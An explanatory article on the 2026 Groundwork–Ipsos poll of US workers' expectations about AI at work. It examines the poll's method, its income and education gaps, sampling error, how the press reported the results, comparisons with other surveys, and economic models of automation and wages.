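# The 2026 Groundwork–Ipsos survey on AI and class among US workers

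## What the survey asked and what workers answered

In June 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,533 people in the US labor force how much they used artificial intelligence at work and what they expected it to do to their jobs. About a third of those with a job thought AI would improve it. According to Semafor, the news outlet that first reported the poll, the share was 40% among workers making $100,000 or more and 19% among those making under $50,000. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative, the group that commissioned the poll, called this "yet another class divide". A class divide here means a difference in outlook or outcomes that follows income, education and type of work.

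The same respondents were far more pessimistic about the economy than about themselves. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse for American workers in general, and Ipsos found this view at every income level.

Groundwork is a progressive think tank and advocacy group in Washington, DC. Michael Linden founded it in 2018, and it is known mostly for its arguments about inflation, corporate profits, student debt and the labor market. Ipsos, a French market research company founded in 1975 that works in 90 markets, interviewed workers from June 11 to June 16, 2026. Both organizations published results on August 3. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described them as the first results of a yearlong study of workers' attitudes to AI.

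Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey*, the document with the questionnaire and the totals, ends with a list of 23 numbered questions on job hunting, pay and security whose results the company is holding for later release. Several would help to explain the AI answers. For instance, Ipsos asked people with jobs how likely they were to lose them in the next three months, and asked respondents whether they worried that the jobs they qualify for will not exist in five to ten years.

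### How Ipsos chose the respondents

Ipsos drew the sample from KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who answer its surveys online. Ipsos recruits members by picking home addresses at random from the Postal Service's list of delivery points and inviting the people who live there, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers who sign themselves up. Members without internet access get a free tablet and connection. This makes KnowledgePanel a probability panel, meaning that every US household has a known, nonzero chance of being invited. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reported an average active membership of 61,073, including 3,749 on the Spanish-language side.

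The company's claim that the resulting data are free from self-selection bias is too strong, because a household can turn down the invitation and a member can ignore a particular survey. But random invitation does keep the sample from being full of people who spend their time looking for things to do online, a distortion that would matter a great deal in a poll about AI.

*Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel* (Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues, 2026), a conference talk by Ipsos researchers, describes how Ipsos selects panel members for each survey. Ipsos first weights the whole panel to the US population, which shows which kinds of people the panel has too few of. It then uses those weights to set each member's chance of selection, so that members who stand for more Americans are more likely to get the survey. The sample is therefore fairly close to the population before Ipsos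 makes any corrections to it.

For the Groundwork survey, 2,022 people aged 18 to 75 took a short screening in English or Spanish, and 1,533 qualified. Of these, 1,309 had a job and 224 did not.

The 224 people whom Groundwork calls unemployed are probably a mixture of people looking for work and people who want a job but are not looking. Ipsos describes its sample as people who are employed or "marginally attached to the workforce", but it uses the second term loosely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) defines marginally attached people as those who are neither working nor looking for work, but who want a job, are available for one and have looked in the past 12 months. People who are actively looking count as unemployed. Ipsos' screening did not separate the two groups. It asked whether people had done any work for pay or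 profit in the previous week and, if not, whether they wanted a full-time, part-time or other job.

Job seekers make up 15% of the interviews but count for only about one person in twenty in percentages for the whole sample. Ipsos weighted the results so that the balance between people with jobs and job seekers matched U-5, a government measure that adds the marginally attached to the officially unemployed. U-5 was 5.3% in May 2026, when the ordinary unemployment rate was 4.3%.

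Before that adjustment, Ipsos had weighted everyone it screened to match the population on gender, age, race, region, education, household income and, among Hispanic respondents, language. Weighting counts some respondents as slightly more than one person and others as slightly less, so that the sample's proportions match the population's. Ipsos also matched party affiliation and the 2024 presidential vote, which matters because the survey's sponsor is progressive. The weighted sample therefore has the national proportions of Trump voters, Harris voters and people who didn't vote.

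The methodology cites the Census Bureau's March 2025 Current Population Survey as the source of most of the population figures, but the news release, Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), cites the 2024 American Community Survey. Both are large official surveys, so the choice between them is unlikely to change any result by much. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points for the whole sample.

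### Who uses AI at work, and why

Ipsos first asked the 1,309 people with jobs how often they used AI tools at work. Eight percent used them several times a day, 9% daily, 12% a few times a week and 10% a few times a month. Another 23% answered "rarely" and 36% "never". In mid-2026, then, about three in ten American workers used AI on the job at least weekly, about four in ten used it at least monthly, and a majority used it rarely or never.

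That total is close to the result of another poll from the same spring. The Society for Human Resource Management surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April and found that 41% used AI for work, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse*.

The 512 people who used AI at least a few times a month answered a follow-up question about whether they used it by choice or because their employer required it. Of these, 25% used it only by choice, 26% mostly by choice, and 34% for a mixture of both reasons. Another 7% used it mostly because their employer required it, and 7% only for that reason. About three in four users therefore gave an answer that allowed for at least some employer pressure. Neither Ipsos nor Groundwork has published these answers by income, so it is unknown whether lower-paid users were more often required to use AI.

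### What they expected AI to do

Ipsos asked people with jobs which of five statements came closest to their view of how AI would affect their own job. The result behind the headlines comes from this "own-job question".

| Answer to the own-job question | Share of workers with a job |
|---|---|
| AI is unlikely to replace my job and will improve it by helping with some tasks | 34% |
| AI won't affect my job | 34% |
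| AI won't replace my job but will make some tasks harder | 12% |
| AI won't replace my job but will make it less fulfilling or satisfying | 12% |
| AI will replace my job | 6% |
| Skipped the question | 2% |

The two "worse" answers total 24%. Including the 6% who expected to be replaced, 30% of workers expected some harm to their own job. The shares who expected an improvement and who expected no change were each slightly larger.

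Ipsos then asked the full sample, including job seekers, how AI was already affecting their line of work. 6% said the impact was very positive, 30% somewhat positive, 20% somewhat negative and 8% very negative, while 34% saw no impact. The totals, 36% positive and 28% negative, are similar to those for the own-job question, although this question was about a whole occupation and the present day.

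The survey also asked everyone who, in general, will benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. Sixteen percent answered only business owners and executives, and 35% answered mostly them, for a total of 51%. Another 27% thought owners and workers would benefit equally. Five percent answered mostly workers and 1% only workers. Fourteen percent thought nobody would benefit, and 3% skipped the question. Only 6% saw workers as the main winners, while 34% expected AI to improve their own job. These views are compatible, because a worker can look forward to some help with reports and still expect most of the money to go to the owners.

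Finally, Ipsos asked workers which of two descriptions better fit what AI in workplaces will do in the US economy, "even if neither is exactly right". Thirty percent chose the description that AI will improve the worker experience by freeing up time from repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones. Sixty-seven percent chose the description that AI will make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and pressing workers to produce more. Three percent skipped the question. Respondents could not answer that AI would make no difference, as they could on the question about their own jobs.

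The pessimistic answer to the question about the whole economy combines two fears, layoffs and a faster pace of work for those who remain. The result doesn't show how many of the 67% who chose it worry mainly about one or the other.

### How the answers differed between groups

Neither organization has published full tables by group. Only selected comparisons are available, most of them in Groundwork Collaborative's one-page brief, *AI at Work* (2026), and a few more in Ipsos' release and the Semafor story. White-collar here means office and professional work, and blue-collar means manual work.

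| Answer | One group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my own job | 40% of higher-paid workers | 19% of lower-paid workers |
| AI will improve my own job | 46% of college graduates | 19% of workers with a high school education |
| AI will make my own job worse | More than one in five lower-paid workers | No figure published |
| AI will replace my job | 10% of lower-paid workers | 5% of "high-wage workers" |
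| AI will replace my job | 12% of Black workers | 4% of white workers |
| Uses AI at work at least monthly | 54% of white-collar workers | 21% of blue-collar workers |
| Uses AI at work at least monthly | About half of higher-paid workers | About a quarter or fewer of lower-paid workers |
| Uses AI at work at least monthly | About half of workers with a bachelor's degree | About a quarter or fewer of those with high school or less |
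| AI is hurting my line of work | 41% of unemployed workers | 27% of employed workers |
| AI is hurting my line of work very much | 17% of unemployed workers | 8% of employed workers |

Groundwork reports that 80% of graduates use AI on the job at least now and then. Among workers it describes as earning "less than $50k and without a college degree", half never do. The quoted words could describe people who are both low-paid and without a degree, or two separate groups. Only about half of graduates use AI monthly, so the 80% must include many who answered "rarely".

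The education gap on the own-job question is 27 points, wider than the 21-point income gap. The two must overlap a good deal, since graduates earn more on average, but the published figures are not enough to separate them. It is also unclear whether the $50,000 and $100,000 figures refer to personal or household income. Groundwork and Semafor write as if they meant personal earnings, but household income is the only income measure in Ipsos' description of its weighting.

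About one in eight Black workers expected AI to replace them, three times the rate among white workers. Nobody has published the share of Black workers who expected an improvement from AI, or any figures for Hispanic or Asian workers.

Unemployed people's darker view of AI has at least two possible explanations. AI may have damaged the fields they worked in, or people without a job may take a darker view of whatever is happening in their field, including AI. A single survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between them. The unemployed barely affect the overall result because they count for only one person in twenty. With that weighting, 27% of the employed and 41% of the unemployed average out to about 28%, the published total.

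### What most lower-paid workers expected

Among lower-paid workers, 19% said AI would improve their own job, more than 20% said it would make their job worse, and 10% said it would replace them. These figures add up to at least 49%. Groundwork did not publicize the remaining share, which was probably the largest. The workers in it, up to about half of the lower-paid group, must have said AI would not affect their job or skipped the question.

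This figure is inferred from rounded numbers, and neither organization has published it. If "more than one in five" means 24%, the remainder drops to 47%, still well above the 36% of all employed workers who answered "no effect" or skipped the question.

Among all employed workers, 24% expected AI to make their job worse. The share among lower-paid workers, reported as "more than one in five," was about the same or possibly a little lower. Lower-paid workers were more likely to expect AI to replace them, at 10% against 6% overall. Between 31% and 34% of lower-paid workers expected one or the other, compared with 30% of all employed workers. On this evidence, they were only slightly more afraid for their own jobs than the average worker.

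Higher-paid workers differed mainly in being more hopeful. Forty percent expected AI to improve their jobs and 5% expected it to replace them, which leaves 55% for all the remaining answers. If they expected a worse job about as often as the average worker (an assumption, since Groundwork published no figure), around 31% would be left for "no effect" and skips. Most of the income gap would then be in how many workers expect AI to help them and how many expect it to have no effect. The subtitle of Groundwork's brief, "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else", fits that pattern poorly, at least for people's own jobs.

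### One's own job and everybody's jobs

Income and education made a large difference to workers' answers about their own jobs but little difference to their answers about the whole economy. Ipsos and Groundwork both describe the expectation that AI will make work worse, held by two-thirds of workers, as "consistent across race, gender, education, and income lines", but neither gives numbers by group with that description. If "consistent" is even roughly right, about two-thirds of higher-paid workers expected AI to harm workers generally. Since 40% of them expected it to improve their own job, and the two shares add up to more than 100%, some must have held both views.

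At least about a third of workers with jobs expected AI to make work worse in America while leaving their own job unchanged or improving it. Job seekers answered the question about the economy but not the one about their own job, though there were too few of them to make much difference. Even if all of them answered "worse" on the economy, about 65% of people with jobs would still have given that answer. The estimate of a third is the difference between that share and the 30% of people with jobs who expected their own to get worse or disappear.

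In the survey, 30% of workers foresaw harm from AI to their own job, and 28% of respondents already saw some in their line of work. When asked about the US economy, 67% were pessimistic. These answers don't necessarily conflict. Someone might think that AI will wreck a minority of jobs and slightly improve some others, and reasonably call that worse for workers overall. The question format must also account for some of the difference, because Ipsos forced a choice on the economy but allowed "no effect" on one's own job. Workers seem to have thought most of the damage would fall on other people's occupations.

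Other pollsters asked different questions in 2026 and got similar results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March, and 70% thought advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities. The share was similar among white-collar workers (71%) and blue-collar workers (73%). But only 30% of people with jobs were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a business analytics professor at Quinnipiac, said people find it easier to predict trouble in the labor market than to imagine it affecting them.

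Quinnipiac also broke down general feelings about AI by household income and found a pattern similar to the Groundwork survey's. The share of adults who were very or somewhat concerned about AI varied little, at 79% in households under $50,000, 83% in those between $100,000 and $200,000, and 76% in those above $200,000. Excitement rose with income, from 29% in the lowest group to 36% between $100,000 and $200,000 and 52% in the highest. The poll covered all adults, many of them not working, and asked about AI in general. Still, the results come from a pollster with no stake in Groundwork's argument, and they support the idea that concern about AI varies much less with income than excitement does.

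Pessimism about US jobs in general and workers' worry about their own jobs have both grown. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adates from late June, days after Ipsos finished its interviews. In it, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year before. In the Quinnipiac polls, the equivalent worry rose from 21% to 30% between April 2025 and March 2026. So far, worry about one's own job has stayed less than half as common as the expectation of fewer jobs overall.

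In these polls, 27% to 30% of workers worry that their jobs will become obsolete, but only 6% told Ipsos that AI would replace theirs. The difference is probably because people can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely.

### How the press told it

Much of the coverage conflated the two questions. NationofChange, a progressive news site, claimed in its headline that two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make "their jobs" worse. The article itself correctly reports that two-thirds expected AI to make the worker experience worse. Thirty percent expected their own job to get worse or disappear, less than half the share in the headline.

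Common Dreams mistakenly combined answers to two different questions. It reported that one-third of workers expected AI to improve their jobs, and that "the rest of the respondents" rejected the idea that AI would take over tedious tasks and support them in harder ones. Instead, it said, two-thirds expected their lives at work to get harder. The mistake is easy to make because the two figures, 34% and 67%, add up to about 100%. But of the 66% of workers who did not expect AI to improve their own job, more than half answered that it would have no effect.

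Groundwork Collaborative's brief kept the two questions apart, introducing one result with "on a macro scale" and the other as an answer about people's own jobs. *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace*, the press release that went with the brief, is less careful. It opens by saying that two-thirds of workers expect AI to make "their work harder", and gives the correct version only further down, in the background notes. It also says that majorities believe the benefits will go to "high earners", but the question was about business owners and executives, and a high earner such as a well-paid engineer is usually neither.

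Elizabeth Pancotti, a Groundwork vice president quoted in the release, goes beyond the published results in two more places. She says workers "report AI putting more pressure on productivity", but the published results don't show workers reporting this. The 67% were predicting what AI will do in the economy, and the answer they chose combined job losses with pressure. Pancotti also describes the workers who expect to gain as high earners in white-collar jobs. This is likely, since many more white-collar workers use AI, but workers' answers about their own jobs have not been published separately for white-collar and blue-collar workers.

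Groundwork Collaborative's *A Working Person's Woes*, a Labor Day release from September 2, 2026, repeats the loosely worded line about "high earners" unchanged, though it now describes the two-thirds figure correctly.

Semafor, which published the results first, reported the own-job question accurately but omitted the whole-economy question. The 19% figure for lower-paid workers comes from its story. Groundwork's brief also contains a 19% figure, but for workers with a high school education, and compares it with the 40% for higher-paid workers, even though one group is defined by education and the other by pay. Both 19% figures may well be correct, because lower-paid workers and workers with a high school education overlap. Ipsos's release mentioned only education when discussing people's expectations for their own jobs.

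## How firm the income gap is

The 40% figure for higher-paid workers appears in both Groundwork Collaborative's brief and Semafor's story, but the 19% figure for lower-paid workers appears only in Semafor's. Common Dreams reported that the share was more than twice as high among higher-paid workers, which is consistent with these figures, but its article quotes Semafor and may have taken the comparison from there.

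Semafor's 19% for income is probably right, because Groundwork shared its results with Semafor first, possibly with tables it has not published. But the brief also gives 19% for workers with a high school education, in the same sentence as the 40%, and someone shortening that sentence into a comparison of incomes could easily have used the wrong figure. A table of the results by income would show whether the 19% is correct.

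### Sampling error

A different random draw of 1,533 people would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of error measures how much difference that luck could make. The 2.7 points that Ipsos reports apply to the whole sample. A comparison between two groups has a larger margin, because each group is smaller than the sample and each brings its own error:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × [p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂])

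Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving an answer in each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard, meaning that the measured difference would fall within the margin of the true one in 95 of 100 random draws. The design effect, d, allows for the precision lost when weighting counts some people more than others. Ipsos puts d at 1.16, so its 1,533 interviews are about as informative as 1,320 unweighted ones.

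Ipsos has not published the sizes of the income groups. If it interviewed 500 higher-paid and 300 lower-paid workers, the margin of error on the gap would be 1.96 × √[1.16 × (0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 300)] ≈ 0.067, or about 7 points. The true gap would then lie between 14 and 28 points. The gap would stay larger than its margin of error even if the groups were much smaller, down to about 40 people each.

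The smaller gaps are another matter.

| Comparison | Gap | Assumed interviews | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my own job: 40% of higher-paid, 19% of lower-paid workers | 21 points | 500 and 300 | ±6.7 |
| The same | 21 points | 200 and 200 | ±9.4 |
| AI will replace my job: 10% of lower-paid, 5% of "high-wage" workers | 5 points | 300 and 500 | ±4.2 |
| The same | 5 points | 200 and 200 | ±5.5 |
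| AI will replace my job: 12% of Black, 4% of white workers | 8 points | 150 and 800 | ±5.8 |

The income gap on replacement is only just larger than its margin of error under the first assumption, and with 200 people in each group it could be chance. The gap before rounding could also be as small as 4.1 points, since 9.5% and 5.4% round to 10% and 5%. Groundwork had dozens of possible comparisons to choose from, because the survey asked several questions and the workforce could be divided in at least four ways. At the 95% standard, about one comparison in twenty will exceed its margin of error even if the groups don't differ. A 5-point gap could have arisen that way, though a 21-point gap is far too large.

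### Personal or household income

Groundwork refers to what workers "earn", but the income groups are probably based on household income. None of the questions that Ipsos lists, published or held back, asks people how much they earn. Panel members fill in a profile when they join, and Pew Research Center's *Ipsos KnowledgePanel and Omnibus methodology* lists household income, but not personal earnings, among the characteristics Ipsos uses to weight the panel. The household income bands used to weight the Groundwork survey also have breaks at $50,000 and $100,000.

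The published percentages also suggest that the survey grouped workers by household income. Somewhat under half of American workers personally earn less than $50,000, and about a fifth earn $100,000 or more. If the survey had grouped workers by personal earnings, about half of the middle group would have had to expect an improvement to bring the average up to 34%. Middle earners would then have been more hopeful than the highest earners, which is hard to believe. By household income, roughly a fifth of workers fall in the lowest group and half in the highest. The middle group's figure is then about 34%, between those of the other two groups.

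That argument assumes Semafor's 19% is correct. If the true figure for lower-paid workers were nearer 30%, the results would also fit personal earnings as the income measure, and the gap would be only about ten points. But there is some gap either way, because Groundwork's figure for the top group, 40%, is above the average of 34%. If half of all workers are in that group, the rest must have averaged about 28%.

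Grouping workers by household income counts a receptionist married to a surgeon as higher-paid. Household income is a reasonable measure of class in the sense of living standards, but a poor way to find out whether people in well-paid jobs expect more from AI than people in badly paid ones. It could make that difference look smaller or larger than it is.

### Income, education and occupation

Better-off workers are more likely than worse-off ones to have a degree, be in mid-career and work at a desk. They also use AI more. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the New York Fed's research blog, reports that 15.9% of workers with incomes below $50,000 use AI at work, compared with 66.3% of those above $200,000. Any of these differences could produce an income gap in hopes for AI, and the published Groundwork–Ipsos results don't include a breakdown that holds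 one constant while varying another.

By a rough calculation, education alone might account for eight points of the 21-point gap between higher-paid and lower-paid workers. The calculation assumes that having a degree affects people's answers and income does not. About four in ten workers are graduates. If 46% of them expect an improvement, about 26% of non-graduates must expect one to give the overall 34%. If graduates make up six in ten higher-paid workers and two in ten lower-paid ones (this is a guess), then 38% of the higher-paid and 30% of the lower-paid would expect an improvement. Finer distinctions, such as between a master's degree and a bachelor's or between an office and a building site, would probably explain more of the gap.

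The education gap is six points wider than the income gap, but chance could produce a difference of that size in groups this small, so the Groundwork survey can't establish whether education or income matters more.

Economists usually separate such influences with a regression, which in effect compares people who are alike in every recorded respect except one. Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) did this for the Boston Fed in *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, using a national survey of about 1,300 household heads from December 2025. They estimated how fear of losing one's job to AI varies with the productivity gains that workers think they get from it, holding income, education, age, gender, industry and location constant. The likelihood of fearing for their job was 6% among workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive, 6% among those who strongly disagreed,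 and 21% among those who were neutral. An average over a whole income group would not show this pattern. Ipsos has the household income, education, age and region of its 1,309 employed respondents, and it asked them about their type of job, so it could run a similar analysis of the own-job question.

### Other surveys that divide workers by income

The pattern in the Groundwork survey also appeared in an earlier one. In October 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 workers how they felt about the future use of AI in the workplace. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that 45% of upper-income workers felt hopeful, compared with 35% of middle-income and 30% of lower-income workers. The shares who felt excited were 39%, 28% and 24%, respectively. Differences in feeling worried or overwhelmed were small or not statistically significant.

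Pew adjusts family income for household size and local prices. For a household of three, the lower tier ends at $49,400 and the upper tier begins at $148,200. Pew's 15-point gap in hope can't show whether the divide has grown since, because its upper tier is more exclusive than the 2026 survey's and its question was about workplaces in general. But with so many respondents, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Pew had no sponsor with an argument to make about class.

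On one question in Pew's survey, lower-income workers were clearly gloomier than upper-income workers, with 37% against 26% thinking AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them personally in the long run. That gives some support to the shaky gap of 10% against 5% in the Groundwork results. The Federal Reserve (2026), reporting on its 2025 survey of household finances, divides workers by education and doesn't find more fear among the least educated. Among workers with a high school degree or less, 17% worried that AI would replace their job, compared with 20% of those with a graduate degree and 23% of those with a bachelor's, the most worried group. Workers with a high school degree or less were also less likely than those with a graduate degree to agree that having AI available would improve their career (12% against 29%).

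Fear has also spread among the most educated since Pew did its interviews. In December 2024, none of the respondents with a doctorate or professional degree told Bracha and colleagues that they feared losing their job to AI. A year later, 14% of those with doctorates and 11% of those with professional degrees did. These are small groups in a modest sample, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the share also rose among workers as a whole, from 5% to 10%.

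In a newer survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, the Philadelphia Fed (2026) asked 2,632 employed people whether they agreed that AI "is affecting my personal job and career opportunities". Twenty-seven percent agreed and 47% disagreed, a balance (agree minus disagree) of −20. The balance was −23 among people with incomes under $40,000 and −11 among those with $150,000 or more. The gap by education was much wider, from −35 for high school or less to +1 for postgraduates. Differences by industry were larger still, with construction at −41 and information, professional and business services at +7.

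The Philadelphia Fed asked about any effect, good or bad, so its results cannot confirm the gap in hope. They fit the inference that many lower-paid workers expect AI not to affect their jobs. They also suggest that answers differ less by income than by schooling or type of work. On a second statement, that AI is affecting the job market overall, the balance stayed between +47 and +54 in every income band. Answers to the Ipsos question about the whole economy similarly hardly varied by income.

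### The wording of the questions

The question about workers' own jobs offered one favorable answer, three unfavorable ones, and "AI won't affect my job". Offering several versions of a view can lead more people to choose it, because different versions appeal to different people. The figure for those who expected some harm (30%) may therefore be a little too high, and the figure for those who expected an improvement (34%) a little too low. Everyone saw the same list, so this alone would not create a difference between rich and poor.

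The wording of the favorable answer may account for some of the 21-point gap. It describes AI "helping me with some work tasks", which is easier to picture for someone who writes reports than for someone who stocks shelves. A warehouse worker who hopes that AI will make shifts more predictable or heavy lifting rarer has no answer that quite fits, and could reasonably choose "won't affect". The format also allowed only one answer, so a worker who told Ipsos that AI would help with some tasks could not add that it would make the job duller. Lin and Parker report percentages that add up to well over 100%, because workers could say they were both hopeful and worried.

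The whole-economy question has a different problem: each answer combines layoffs with work pressure. Someone who expects layoffs but easier work for those who remain agrees with half of each answer, and would probably pick the pessimistic one because losing a job is worse than having a tedious one. Combining the two issues could also hide a class difference. If lower-paid workers chose the pessimistic answer because they feared layoffs and higher-paid workers chose it because they expected pressure to produce more, or the other way round, the totals would look equally pessimistic at every income.

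The 67% also comes from a question with no neutral answer. The Philadelphia Fed used a five-point scale, and about a quarter of its respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AI was affecting the job market. If a similar share of Ipsos' respondents had chosen a middle option, both the 67% and the 30% on the other side would have been noticeably lower. The question about who benefits is better balanced, with as many answer options favoring workers as owners.

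Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. If Ipsos asked the AI questions in the order in which it lists them, people said how often they used AI just before they judged its effect on their job. Answering "never" might have made them more likely to answer "won't affect", and lower-paid workers answered "never" more often. The question about whether owners or workers benefit would also have come immediately before the one about the whole economy. Ipsos does not state whether the AI questions came before or after those on layoffs and the cost of living.

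### What the sponsor could influence

An advocacy group that pays for a poll can choose the subject, influence the wording, and decide which results to promote and when. It has much less control over the answers once a company like Ipsos draws the sample, weights the responses and publishes the questions with their totals. Anyone can then judge the wording and see that 34% of workers expected no effect on their job, which is not in Groundwork's brief. The numbering of the AI questions has no gaps, so Groundwork does not appear to have dropped one with an awkward result.

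Groundwork had the most freedom in choosing comparisons between groups, because Ipsos published totals only for the whole sample. The brief gives the share of lower-paid workers who expect a worse job, but no matching figure for higher-paid workers. It also compares the share of lower-paid and less educated workers who never use AI with the share of graduates who do. When both figures count users, the difference is 50% against 80%, which is still large but less stark than it first looks. The income gap in hope is also one of these selected comparisons, and Ipsos left it out of its own release.

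Holding questions back is normal in a study that will run for a year. The last of the 23 questions asks people with jobs which description best fits their current job. With those answers and a full table by income, readers could see whether a well-paid electrician thinks about AI more like other electricians or like other well-paid people.

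## The view that AI is widening a class divide

Groundwork Collaborative interprets its survey as a sign that AI will make an unequal economy more unequal. Its press release links the results to an "increasingly K-shaped economy", in which the well-off keep doing better while everyone else does worse. Groundwork's Elizabeth Pancotti said that bosses who promise easier work with AI "are pulling a fast one".

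Alex Jacquez focuses more on who gets the money. In a May 2026 interview with The New Republic, Jacquez accepted that Democrats can't stop AI from putting some people out of work, but argued that they can make sure the benefits don't all go to the rich, stop companies from using AI to raise prices, and give people who lose their jobs enough help to find new ones.

Groundwork argues that business owners will gain from AI at the expense of their workers, and that well-paid workers will gain while low-paid workers won't. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if AI took over half the work of a software engineer earning $200,000 and the employer kept the savings, an owner would gain and a high earner would lose. The press release blurs the two claims by referring loosely to "high earners".

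The question about who benefits from AI is relevant to the claim about owners. But most of the 51% who saw owners and executives as the winners answered "mostly", which leaves some benefit for workers, and workers who gain less than their bosses have not necessarily lost anything. The question about the whole economy, on which 67% expected a worse experience for workers, more closely addresses whether owners gain "at workers' expense". The question about respondents' own jobs, which showed a 21-point gap between higher-paid and lower-paid workers, is relevant to the claim about pay.

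All of these are expectations. Finding out whether AI has reduced the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers, requires data on wages and profits.

### How automation can raise output and lower pay

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have worked out how a technology can make a country richer but some of its workers poorer. They model production as a list of tasks that employers can give to people or machines, and a machine may become cheaper than a person at one of those tasks.

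1. The employer gives the task to the machine. Money that used to go on wages now goes to whoever owns the machine.
2. The people who did the task compete for the tasks still open to them, which pushes their pay down.
3. Production gets cheaper. Customers or owners spend what they save, and this raises demand for the work that people still do, including work in other industries.
4. In time, new tasks may appear that people do better than machines.

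Displaced workers end up worse off if the loss of tasks outweighs the extra demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) credited new tasks with much of the growth in wages and jobs since the Industrial Revolution, but worried that commercial AI was heading toward more automation instead of creating new tasks.

A small example shows how the numbers can work. Take an economy with ten tasks, where customers always spend the same amount on each. A hundred clerks do four of the tasks, fifty technicians do five, and machines do one. Output is worth $10 million a year, so each task brings in $1 million. Pay then follows from a simple formula:

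pay per worker = output × (the group's tasks ÷ all tasks) ÷ workers in the group

Now AI takes over one task and total output rises by 10%, so that each task brings in $1.1 million.

| | Before | AI takes a clerical task | AI takes a technical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $10 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Pay per clerk | $40,000 | $33,000 | $44,000 |
| Pay per technician | $100,000 | $110,000 | $88,000 |
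| Income of machine owners | $1 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Labor share | 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the model, both of Groundwork's claims hold if AI takes a clerical task. Owners more than double their income while the total paid to workers falls from $9 million to $8.8 million, and the pay gap between technicians and clerks widens. If AI takes a technical task, owners do just as well but the pay gap narrows. The claim about pay therefore depends on whose tasks AI takes, which the model does not predict.

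The example assumes that everyone keeps working and that clerks can't become technicians. In practice, employers seldom cut wages by 17.5%, so some clerks would probably lose their jobs instead.

The outcome also depends heavily on how good the AI is. For the clerks to break even after losing one task in four, output would have to rise by a third. If it rose by half, they would earn $45,000, more than before AI arrived. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* uses this reasoning to conclude that workers should hope AI is far better than people at the jobs it replaces. An AI only slightly cheaper than a clerk is the worst case for clerks, because it takes over the task and creates little new demand. New tasks would also help clerks. If an eleventh task appeared that only they could do, and output rose to $12.1 million, they would earn $44,000.

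Acemoglu, with David Autor and Simon Johnson, has since used this to argue for steering the technology. In *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), they call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable. By this definition, technologies that create new tasks are always pro-worker and automation never is. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the definition in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), arguing that it would imply tractors and automatic telephone switches were bad for workers.

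The tractor is a fair example, since few people would want to go back to farming without it. Acemoglu and Restrepo don't dispute that automation has made countries richer, but they deny that it automatically makes everyone richer. The gains can also take a long time to reach workers. In a discussion reported in Common Dreams' *Khanna Asks Elon Musk If He's OK With Billionaire Tax*, Representative Ro Khanna of California said British wages fell for 60 years in the Industrial Revolution while the country grew wealthy. Economic historians more often describe wages in that period as stagnant than as falling, but that would still mean two generations without higher pay.

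Some of Groundwork's allies think this view blames technology too much. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, argues that productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment or inequality. It says workers lost ground in recent decades because unions declined, the federal minimum wage lost value and the government stopped prioritizing low unemployment. On this account, employers can use AI to squeeze workers when workers have no power to resist, so the best AI policy is mostly ordinary labor policy.

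### The Working Families Power poll

Working Families Power, a research and organizing group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters in June 2026. According to The New Republic, the pollsters defined "working class" by family income, education, type of work, home ownership, and whether people would have any financial security if they lost their job. This is a much better measure of class than any in the Groundwork survey. A receptionist married to a surgeon probably counts as higher-paid in Groundwork's figures, but would be unlikely to count as working class in this poll.

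Seventy-three percent of these voters were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 58% thought it would hurt working-class families overall. Sixty-two percent worried about their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them. That is about twice the share of workers who worry about their own job in other polls, but it also includes voters worried about a spouse's or friend's job.

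The poll can't show a class divide, because only working-class voters answered it. The 73% is close to the 70% of all adults who told Quinnipiac in March that AI would reduce job opportunities. If anything, the similarity fits Ipsos' finding that people at every income are about equally pessimistic about the economy. Majorities of the voters polled expected AI to hurt office staff, writers and designers as well as truck drivers and retail workers, so they didn't see it as a threat mainly to badly paid work.

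Seventy-three percent of respondents agreed with a slogan that AI should serve working people, and not only enrich billionaires while others fear for their jobs. The slogan is hard to disagree with, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly people feel.

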